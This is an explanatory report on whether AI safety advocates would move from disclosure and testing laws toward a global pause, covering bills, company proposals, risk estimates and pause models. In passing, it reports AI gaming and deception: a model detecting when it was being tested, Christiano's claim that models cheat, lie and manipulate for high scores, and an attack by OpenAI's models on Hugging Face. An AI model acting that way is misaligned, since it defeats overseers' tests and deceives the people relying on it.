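# Whether AI safety advocates would escalate from incremental regulation toward a global pause on AI development

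## What AI safety advocates ask for, from disclosure rules to a global ban

AI safety advocates are people and groups who seek government policy to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. The policies they favour range from a requirement that companies publish their safety plans to an international halt on building more powerful systems. Some critics of regulation think the mild requests lead to the drastic ones, because somebody who believes that AI may well kill everyone will not be content with a disclosure law and will treat each new law as a step towards a worldwide pause. Judging that claim requires knowing what advocates want now and being clear about what would count as "asking for more".

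### Why some people fear extinction

The worry mostly concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Developers shape a system's aims only indirectly, through training, so a system could end up pursuing something its makers never intended. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more energy, material and computing power, and humans need the same resources to live. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two well-known statements of the argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people consist of useful atoms and depend on many more local resources, so that extinction could follow quickly. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, thought a superintelligence would probably not care about people either way, and would wipe them out in the course of doing something else. Speed adds to the fear. In recursive self-improvement,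 AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and a full version of it might make humans likelier to lose control, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from near zero to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, puts the figure at effectively zero. These numbers are less precise than they look. Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner of that award, appears at 10–20% in one of these papers and at 50% in *The three main doctrines on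 the future of AI*. The estimates are also hard to compare because some are of literal extinction and others of a permanent loss of human control.

Surveyed AI researchers give lower estimates of the risk than the most prominent people do. When Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors asked researchers about it, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. For one wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those answers with those of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, where the median was between 40% and 60% before anyone had spoken. People who attend such an event are not a representative sample, but people who become advocates select themselves in much the same way.

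### The range of requests

Nearly all the requests concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Here they are in rough order of strength.

| Request | What a company could no longer do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Keep its safety plans and serious accidents to itself |
| Mandatory testing and outside evaluators | Release a frontier model that only its own staff have checked |
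| Licensing | Train or release a frontier model without a regulator's prior permission |
| Limits on computing power | Train a model with more computing power than a legal ceiling allows |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Hand over to its AI systems the research that produces their successors |
| Pacing | Raise capabilities as fast as its money and chips permit |
| Conditional pause | Build more capable systems once a stated danger appears, or before a stated safeguard exists |
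| Indefinite global pause | Build systems above a set level in any country, with no date for resuming |

Incremental regulation usually means disclosure, incident reporting, testing and audits, and it allows AI development to continue. The mildest version appeals even to people who are wary of any AI regulation. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser mainly concerned about overregulation by the states, set out a federal bill in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. It would require large developers to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks, and makers of widely used models to publish how they intend those models to behave. The bill would not restrict AI development itself, and it would stop states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years.

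Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would require much more. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers who train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic used in training) and who also have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell a government agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. Qualified outsiders would test their models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that teams of outside evaluators also work inside the company with access like that of employees, much as regulators sometimes place supervisors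 in banks. Such a team could watch the training process and check whether the company keeps its promises, which nobody can do by testing a finished model.

Anthropic's framework would let an agency block or withdraw a model, which brings testing close to licensing. The remaining difference is that a company needs approval before it can proceed under a licensing law, but can go ahead until officials act if they only have a power to block. Rodriguez (2026), in a guide for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a version of licensing in which a company whose model reaches a dangerous level of capability must show that it can control the model before making it more powerful. Rodriguez likes the logic but doubts that the tests are reliable. In safety testing, OpenAI's model Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. This affects how the requests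 rank, because a licensing law works as a pause if no test can satisfy the regulator, even if its sponsors didn't intend one.

A ceiling on computing power would let governments count chips instead of judging each model. Rodriguez's version would rise slowly over time. Its weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same hardware, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in early 2025. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* mentions some blunter measures that are often discussed, including taxes on tokens (the units of text a model processes) and moratoriums on new data centres.

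The proposal on recursive self-improvement getting the most attention in late 2026 is a speed limit rather than a ban. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable successor, and he compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*). Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI objected that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

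Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability without stopping them. Company leaders and staff took up the word in 2026, and Amodei says explicitly that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Many supporters have asked for less than pacing. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has drawn up a plan for a US–Chinese slowdown agreement under which the economy would still roughly double every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

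Some pause commitments set conditions for starting a pause, and others set conditions for ending one. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards, as quoted in the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Anthropic has since dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop, as thezvi records in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. An indefinite pause has no fixed end date, though it need not last forever. A global pause needs agreement among governments that currently trust each other very little.

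The order in the table is rough. A strict ban on recursive self-improvement could hold a company back more than mild pacing would, and a short pause might barely hold it back. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, reports that none of the debaters defended a simple six-month halt, partly because most people thought the companies would need longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway.

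### Slowdown, pause and ban

David Manheim, who took part in that debate, was surprised by how misleading its terms were and thought many opponents were attacking something other than what supporters wanted. Most of the confusion is over the words "slowdown", "pause" and "ban". In a slowdown, capabilities keep rising, but at a lower rate. In a pause, developers stop building systems above some level of capability or computing power, while everyone keeps using existing systems. A ban forbids one kind of system with no plan to allow it later, but companies may continue working on systems below the prohibited level.

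A single bill can contain more than one of these. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced development, and provides for up to 20 years in prison for violations. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. That threshold is far lower than the usual meaning of superintelligence, so the ban would apply much sooner than the bill's title suggests. A statement backed by Hinton and Bengio, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes in a separate bill on data centres, also calls for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, but one that would last only until scientists broadly agree that building it will be safe, which makes it closer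 to an indefinite pause.

### Who is asking

Incremental policy groups work on the text of particular laws. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at one such group, LawAI, agreed with many of the legislative proposals that Amodei published in November 2026. He called for a strong federal bill to enact them but doubted that Anthropic would support it. Pause campaigns appeal to the public, as Holly Elmore did when she led protests at Meta's San Francisco office in 2023.

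Among company leaders and staff, Amodei has gone furthest in asking for legislation, but he still rejects the strongest requests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. By contrast, Bernie Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, has dismissed calls for more safety rules as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

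People's positions change over time. Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* classifies Altman as "shifted": he favoured regulation in 2023, had softened his position by mid-2025, and was ready for a slower pace in September 2026.

### Four meanings of escalation

Critics who predict escalation may mean that the same people will ask for more, so that an advocate who now wants testing rules will later want a pause. The reason for such a change matters as much as the change itself. In success-driven escalation, advocates ask for more because lawmakers granted their earlier requests. Event-driven escalation follows an accident, a new capability or a change in public opinion. The two can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic, for example, first backed transparency bills and later asked for mandatory tests. Amodei attributed the change to the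 havoc that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had caused in cybersecurity, but by then California had also enacted one of the transparency bills.

Another prediction is that the movement's centre will shift, which can happen without anyone changing their mind. Newcomers may bring stronger demands, or moderates may leave once they have the law they wanted. The coalition was already broad in September 2026, when Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, both spoke at a conference in Washington. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that Sanders asked for an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon asked for a slower pace, a national regulator and a complete break with China over AI. Whether Sanders or Bannon ends up speaking for the movement has little to do with whether a policy group's staff sincerely want only an audit rule.

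Regulators might also widen the rules themselves. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to temporary moratoriums that became permanent and to nuclear regulation so strict that hardly anyone built a plant for decades. Some current proposals deliberately leave room for expansion. Anthropic's June framework calls for reviewing its criteria at least once a year. Amodei's November principles would let an agency extend the 60- to 90-day wait at its own discretion, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

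Another worry is that companies will use the rules for their own ends. Opponents accuse advocates of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). Some people who favour regulation have a related suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it proposes to slow. Company influence over the rules could as easily produce too little restraint as too much. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, warn that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

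Escalation would mainly mean that the same advocates ask for more or that the movement's centre shifts toward stronger demands, and the rest of this report focuses on those two possibilities. Regulators' overreach and companies' self-interest may be good reasons to oppose a bill, but they are poor evidence of what advocates will ask for next.

### Asking for a pause and obtaining one

Advocates who would ask for a global pause may have no prospect of getting one. In September 2026, the two governments that matter most rejected even pacing, a much weaker request. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump said no and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026),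 American legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, though Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass something despite an unenthusiastic White House. Common Dreams noted that on the day in September when Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban, two other members of the House introduced a bill for voluntary guidelines on AI agents.

Advocates' demands depend on their beliefs and aims, but what they get also depends on voters, presidents, companies and the Chinese government. So even if a critic is right that many advocates would accept a global pause, the critic could still be wrong that passing a disclosure law makes one more likely.

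## The argument that belief in a high extinction risk leads to ever larger demands

Critics who expect escalation start from what advocates say they believe. Suppose an advocate thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone. A law that makes companies publish their safety plans might lower that chance a little, but nobody who really believed the estimate would be satisfied. The advocate would ask for something stronger, now with allies in the legislature and a record of winning. That wouldn't remove most of the danger either, so another request would follow. On this view, the requests can't stop until every country has agreed not to build superintelligence, because never building it is the only sure way to avoid being killed by it.

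The argument holds only if advocates believe the risk of extinction is high, modest laws would leave most of that risk in place, people act on what they believe, and each success gives advocates more influence.

### How well the premises hold up

Most of the prominent advocates who publish an estimate of extinction risk put it at 10% or more, which is high enough for the argument to apply. Some people inside the AI companies share the fear. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which means trying to make AI pursue the aims its developers intend. He has publicly given a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade, as Matthew Petti noted in Reason in September 2026.

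Advocates also agree that these laws are modest. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls SB 53, the transparency law that California adopted in 2025, a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national framework. The law assigns no one to verify that companies keep their commitments, sets no standard for those commitments and creates no emergency powers. It also doesn't require a company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already in use to reduce that risk. Critics could cite the timing as strong evidence for their argument, since ARI called the bill a first step two months after California's legislators voted on it. But a law that supplied everything ARI found missing would still be incremental regulation.

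Whether people act on their estimates is less clear. Some do, at real personal sacrifice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that its product could destroy humanity. thezvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan left a Google team designing faster AI chips because AI already seemed to be progressing too fast. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but was still leading a team at Anthropic. So you can't tell from somebody's estimate whether they will quit the industry or work inside it.

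The evidence that legislative success brings influence is weaker still. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. When he went to Washington in the autumn of 2026 to meet one representative, about six members of Congress came through the room asking how much time was left and what they should do. No new law had caused this change, which thezvi attributes to Coxon's resignation and to an attack in July by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, another AI company. Representative Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, became worried by reading the book. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. A legislative victory may help in less visible ways, for example by giving a group experienced lobbyists,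 but the July attack did far more for advocates in 2026 than SB 53 had.

### Barnett's trend and the critics who came later

The prediction that requests would grow is at least three years old. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, observed that before 2022 people worried about AI risk almost never called for strict regulation straight away, and that by September 2023 such calls were commonplace. Barnett thought the main reasons were that AI had improved and that the public had started paying attention. The natural inference was that further improvement would bring more calls for regulation, and that those calls would ask for more. Ideas that sounded absurd in 2023 might become mainstream, possibly including an indefinite pause, especially if effective altruists pushed for them. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and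 many early advocates came from it.)

This is a prediction that events will drive advocates to escalate. Advocates had won hardly any legislation by September 2023, so success can't explain the trend Barnett saw. The trend was also short and spanned the release of ChatGPT, when people voiced nearly every opinion about AI more loudly. Barnett called the evidence anecdotal and didn't think it was obvious where the process would end.

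A concession later in the same essay supports the critics' argument more than the trend does. Barnett opposed an indefinite pause because maintaining one for decades would probably require a global police state. Yet he agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, and objected only that nobody had shown one was imminent. If a high enough risk would lead an opponent of pausing to accept a police state, it is reasonable to wonder how far people who already believe in the risk would go.

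Ben Landau-Taylor came closest to stating the sincere version of the escalation argument, in Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). He wrote that the AI safety coalition wants to slow AI research through onerous regulation or halt it by force, and that most members see a halt as "desirable but impractical to achieve". If he is right, advocates make moderate requests because they think a halt is politically out of reach, and they might ask for one as soon as the politics improved. His remark is an outsider's impression, made in passing. He also didn't expect advocates to get a halt. He thought that a US government convinced of AI's importance would develop it for military use, as it had done with other powerful technologies.

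Companies have raised the same fear about particular bills. AI companies opposed SB 53 as the first step down a slippery slope, according to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). The bill mainly required reporting and was milder than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. OpenAI warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to California's 1970 environmental review law, which looked like a simple requirement but ended up exposing building projects to long court battles. This comparison is a good reason to worry about how courts and officials will use a law, but it has little bearing on what the law's sponsors will ask for next. Opponents of SB 1047 had criticized the sponsors more directly. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* tied the bill to a well-funded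 movement that had already pushed to pause AI research.

James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, writing in The Blaze (2026), noted that Amodei's published plan for pacing AI development starts with outside evaluators, moves on to coordination among companies in democracies and eventually seeks agreements with governments such as China's. Czerniawski feared that each more powerful model would become an automatic excuse for more government control, and that foreign officials would end up limiting what Americans may build. Amodei did set out those steps, but they lead to an internationally agreed slowdown, and he opposes a pause. Common Dreams reports that he has also said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, so his opposition depends on a belief that could change.

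### Sincere belief and hidden agendas

The best-known officials who attack AI safety advocates mostly make a different accusation, that the fear is a cover for other aims. David Sacks said in May 2025 that Anthropic had "an agenda", and by October he was calling it a strategy of regulatory capture, meaning that the company wanted rules to protect it from competitors. In August 2026 he said a proposed testing body was a repackaged version of the AI regulator Amodei had always wanted, one modelled on drug regulation (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these remarks). Vice President JD Vance found it odd that companies were begging for regulation and thought it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). President Trump went further, blaming a "SICK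 conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026) and calling the companies' fears a hoax (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the movement, made the accusation most fully in September 2026. It said advocates posed as neutral experts while "quietly advancing" a political project to put AI under the control of approved companies and a kind of United Nations for AI.

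The two accusations lead to different predictions. Sincere believers should ask for more when the danger seems to grow, and should accept rules that hurt their own side. People who want control of AI should oppose a global pause, because they need development to continue under friendly management. The newsletter's own articles show how hard it is to tell which accusation is true. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* concedes that most of the people it attacks are sincere about the risk. It says that the hard core would like to halt AI entirely, but would settle for putting their friends in charge. Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'*, from April, describes the moratorium on data centres proposed by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as the visible demand, and government approval of every AI product as the real ambition. If advocates are demanding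 a pause in order to get licensing, they are moving in the opposite direction from the one that critics of modest laws fear.

Sacks has proposed a reasonable test of sincerity. In a post of September 13, 2026, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he told Amodei and Altman that if their unreleased models were so frightening, they could slow down without anybody's permission. At the time, as TechRadar noted, none of the companies backing the idea had publicly named a model it would delay. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. That is a short delay for a company whose staff talk about extinction, but no law required it. The test isn't conclusive, because a company that thinks its rivals are more reckless has an honest reason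 to want a rule that binds them too.

Companies also discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which is evidence against the cover story. thezvi, who favours much stronger rules, argues that if companies were using fear as marketing, they would encourage such talk, and worried employees wouldn't keep resigning in order to speak.

Wanting more than a bill contains is not a hidden agenda either. After Anthropic's draft of a federal AI safety bill leaked, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that it "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law". Almost any group that lobbies for a bill could say the same, and Cimino said it in public. One reaction to the draft is better evidence of rising demands. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi wrote that the company seemed content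 with a compromise that "I would now find unacceptable even if the terms were good". The word "now" suggests that thezvi's demands have risen, but Congress had granted nothing in the meantime, so the rise is unlikely to have come from success.

### When a believer would back the next restriction

The sincere version of the argument is specific enough to test with arithmetic. A person who cares about consequences backs the next restriction if

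(risk removed − risk added) × value at stake > cost.

The risk removed is how far the restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points. The risk added is how far it raises that chance in other ways, for example by driving research into secret military projects. The value at stake is whatever a catastrophe would destroy. The cost is everything else people give up, such as earlier cures and faster growth.

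The advocate from the start of this section puts the risk at 20%. If a first law cut it to 19%, the law would be worth having as long as it sacrificed less than 1% of the value at stake. Suppose a global pause would then remove nine more points but add three, because some countries raced ahead or worked in secret. The risk would end up at 13%, and the advocate would favour the pause as long as it sacrificed less than 6% of the value at stake. If the pause instead added ten points, the risk would rise to 20%. The advocate would then oppose the pause even if it had no other downside, despite starting from the same estimate of the risk.

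People do make such calculations, and they often leave out the risk that a pause would add. One reader of Barnett's essay replied that a pause lasting decades would be a good bet even if it gave only a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe. This argument is hard to dispute if pausing is harmless.

In this example, the advocate already had nearly the same reason to want a pause before the first law passed, when the risk was 20%. Passing the law didn't create that wish, though it may have made asking for a pause seem more worthwhile. A much stronger law could remove the wish. If mandatory testing cut the risk to 4%, and a pause would remove about half of that but add three percentage points of risk, the advocate would be better off stopping at testing. Critics who want to prevent a pause therefore have some reason to prefer an effective law to a weak one, provided they think any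 law can be effective.

Whether a higher estimate of extinction risk makes a pause look better depends on where the risk added by the pause comes from. The pause in the example removes 9 of 19 points, or about 47% of the remaining risk. Suppose it would remove the same share for somebody with a much lower or higher estimate. Some of the added risks don't depend on how dangerous AI is. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would make permanent worldwide tyranny more likely, which would be just as bad if AI turned out to be harmless. The risk from racing does depend on how dangerous AI is. If a pause hands the lead to a careless developer, the added danger is that developer's AI, which anyone who thinks AI is very dangerous must also consider very dangerous.

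| Risk without a pause | Risk if the pause adds 3 points | Risk if the pause adds 10 points | Risk if the pause adds danger in proportion (10/19 of the estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.1% | 11.1% | 2.1% |
| 19% | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 29.3% | 36.3% | 52.6% |

If a pause adds a fixed three percentage points of risk, it reduces the total for anyone whose estimate is above about 6%. If it adds a fixed ten points, the threshold is about 21%. So the critics are partly right, because among people who agree about everything else, those with the highest estimates will often be the first to want a pause. But when the added risk rises in step with the estimate, as in the last column, a pause increases the total for everyone.

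### The further beliefs that a demand for a pause requires

Somebody with a high estimate of extinction risk will therefore want a global pause only if they also believe that delay would improve safety, that the pause would create little danger of its own, and that the added safety is worth what people would give up for it. People dispute all three beliefs, including people who take the risk seriously.

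Landau-Taylor denies that delaying AI would make it safer. He calls it silly to assume that slower development means more careful development, and says that supporters of delay can't explain how it would help, except for Yudkowsky, who would wait for breakthroughs in enhancing human intelligence. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* accepts that AI carries immense risks but holds that the movement's proposals can't meaningfully reduce them. Its example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries ratified when five recognised powers had the bomb. Four more countries have acquired it since. The usual answer to Landau-Taylor is that safety researchers would use the extra time, but Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan models a regulator who promises both to keep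 the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. In the main scenario, the regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. For a given ceiling, the less productive someone expects the research to be, the longer the delay they need, and someone who doubts that it will ever work may see no point in a temporary pause.

The danger a pause would create depends heavily on who else joins it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a leading country is six months ahead of its rival, and its inputs are illustrative rather than estimates of real risks.

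| Policy in Gan's scenario | Chance of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Both pause for 24 months and keep to the deal | 6.7% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months, and moves its research computers to safety work | 29% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months, and uses its computers to serve customers | 71% |
| Only the leader makes its researchers use older AI models | 87% |
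| Only the leader caps the monthly risk | 97% |

Surprisingly, the rules in the bottom two rows do harm when a rival is racing, because they slow the leader late, when AI is at its most powerful, and give the rival time to catch up. Without a rival, the rule on older models would cut the leader's own risk from 75% to 68%, and the cap would cut it to 65%. A believer who accepted these numbers might support a mutual pause but oppose a one-sided cap, which most people would consider the milder request. Such a believer's demands would not grow steadily from mild restrictions to strong ones.

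The favourable figure for a one-sided pause depends on the assumption that the danger is over once one country reaches the end of the modelled period. If the rival carries on regardless, the leader's pause leaves the risk at 94%, compared with 99% for a race. A mutual pause also becomes harder to sustain over time, because both countries keep accumulating chips. At the start, the rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, but after two years it would need less than six. On Gan's main assumptions, the two governments have good reason to keep the agreement for only about 19 months, less than the 24-month pause in the table. Someone who accepts all of this could want a pause of a year and a half but reject an indefinite one.

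People who fear AI disagree about these dangers. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, reports that Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, opposes the idea that worried companies should stop at once whether or not others do. Decker opposes it too, because the trailing companies would catch up and the leaders would lose the margin that lets them take precautions. Decker also thinks that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. By contrast, Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the stakes of too much regulation minuscule compared with those of too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, and compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let you put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Her premises lead almost directly to a pause, but she wrote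 the post because she keeps meeting people who don't share them.

The last belief concerns what a catastrophe would destroy. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Without a great medical advance, all of them will eventually die, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many versions of his model, the best policy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, then by a rough calculation, the six percentage points of risk that the pause removed in the favourable example would justify a delay of at most about eight years.

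Counting future generations changes the answer. Barnett recalls that two decades earlier, Bostrom had considered the same kind of question from a utilitarian standpoint that included everyone who might ever live. Bostrom concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it lowered the risk by one percentage point.

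## The reply that most advocates do not ask for a pause

Defenders of incremental regulation reply that these calculations are irrelevant because most people working on AI laws ask for something much milder than a pause. Some who fear extinction even think a pause would make it more likely. Legislatures vote on the text of a bill, so anyone who wants a pause later will have to win another vote.

### What incremental groups request

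ARI found California's SB 53 inadequate, and its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) describes the federal law the group would prefer. The law would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A regulator would set minimum standards for their safety plans. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Each company would report confidentially to the government every quarter on how much of its AI research it had automated, and would have four business days to report any major change.

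When announcing the plan, ARI's president, Brad Carson, compared AI companies to carmakers, banks and drug companies, and asked for guardrails "while enabling continued innovation". Governments have regulated all of those industries for decades without trying to close them.

Some of ARI's other requests would speed up AI development. ARI's *Our Priorities* includes easier permits for data centres and the power plants that supply them, money for AI research in medicine and materials science, and continued American leadership at the frontier. A group secretly working towards a halt could have left out data centres, so their inclusion is better evidence of ARI's aims than the absence of a pause from the list. But the list also includes reporting rules that would let the government track large computing clusters, and a requirement that cloud companies check who their customers are, which ARI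 says is needed to keep powerful AI away from China and criminals. A government enforcing a pause would also want both measures, because it would need to know where the large clusters were and who was using them.

Neither document proposes a global pause or rules one out. The blueprint would let senior officials temporarily stop a company from developing, using or releasing a dangerous system. ARI also thinks disputes over whether a safeguard is good enough should stop work until they are settled. These powers apply to one company at a time, so others could carry on.

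The Alliance for Secure AI seeks support from both parties. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, helped build the Tea Party movement. In *Our Priorities*, the group asks for "baseline standards for evaluating advanced models before and after deployment". In 2025, International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative* described the group as "not calling for a halt to AI innovation", though the wording is the article's, not Steinhauser's.

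Steinhauser told Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, that the Alliance wants to prevent AI's harms so that people can enjoy its benefits. But Shapira, who doubts that incremental laws will come fast enough, also said that Steinhauser and his wife Randan, who runs the group's work with churches, defend such laws as "necessary coalition-building that leads to superintelligence regulation". That sounds a lot like success-driven escalation, planned in advance and described in public. The wording is Shapira's, and "superintelligence regulation" could mean anything from strict testing to a ban. Still, this is a fair example for critics who suspect that some incremental groups see their first laws as a step towards stronger ones.

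Two groups are too few to show what most advocates want. But some established organisations are asking Congress for supervision of the AI industry while it continues to operate, and at least one of them expects to ask for more.

### Why some people who fear AI oppose a pause

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Nora Belrose wrote that a worldwide pause was probably unattainable and that the institutions needed to enforce one would be dangerous. She therefore focused on the pause she considered realistic, in which some countries stop and others continue. She gave three reasons to expect such a pause to increase the risk of catastrophe.

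Belrose argued first that a pause would harm alignment research. Researchers make progress by trying a method on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could already align quite well. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and instead produced theories that she considered of little use and, in some cases, misleading.

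Belrose also expected a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended. Most proposals covered software but left companies free to design better chips, which have many other uses. If the computing power that a dollar buys kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. Belrose thought nearly all the danger from misaligned AI came from jumps like this, because people would have too little time to notice and fix mistakes. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she doubted that politicians would do it carefully.

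Finally, work would move underground or abroad. A secret laboratory in a country that had paused could rent computers in another country over the internet. The least cautious researchers would take jobs with foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home, and governments that had not joined the pause would compete to attract investment.

The first reason has weakened most since 2023. Rodriguez notes that researchers could keep studying existing models if companies stopped building stronger ones, and existing models are now far more capable than GPT-4. Researchers can also learn more from how these models misbehave. Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models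 that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. Belrose had expected training to remove a secret plan almost automatically, since it can adjust every part of the model. If Christiano is right, alignment researchers have plenty left to learn from today's models, and a pause would hinder them less than Belrose feared. It would still hold them back if the worst problems appear only in stronger systems.

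Belrose's second reason depended partly on her view that progress would be gradual without a pause, and she referred readers to an essay by Christiano on the subject. In his lectures of November 2026, Christiano expected much faster gains within a year or two, as AI automates AI research. A sudden jump may therefore come whether or not anyone pauses. Chips would still accumulate during a pause, so Belrose's mechanism still applies, but she was comparing a pause with more gradual progress than Christiano expects.

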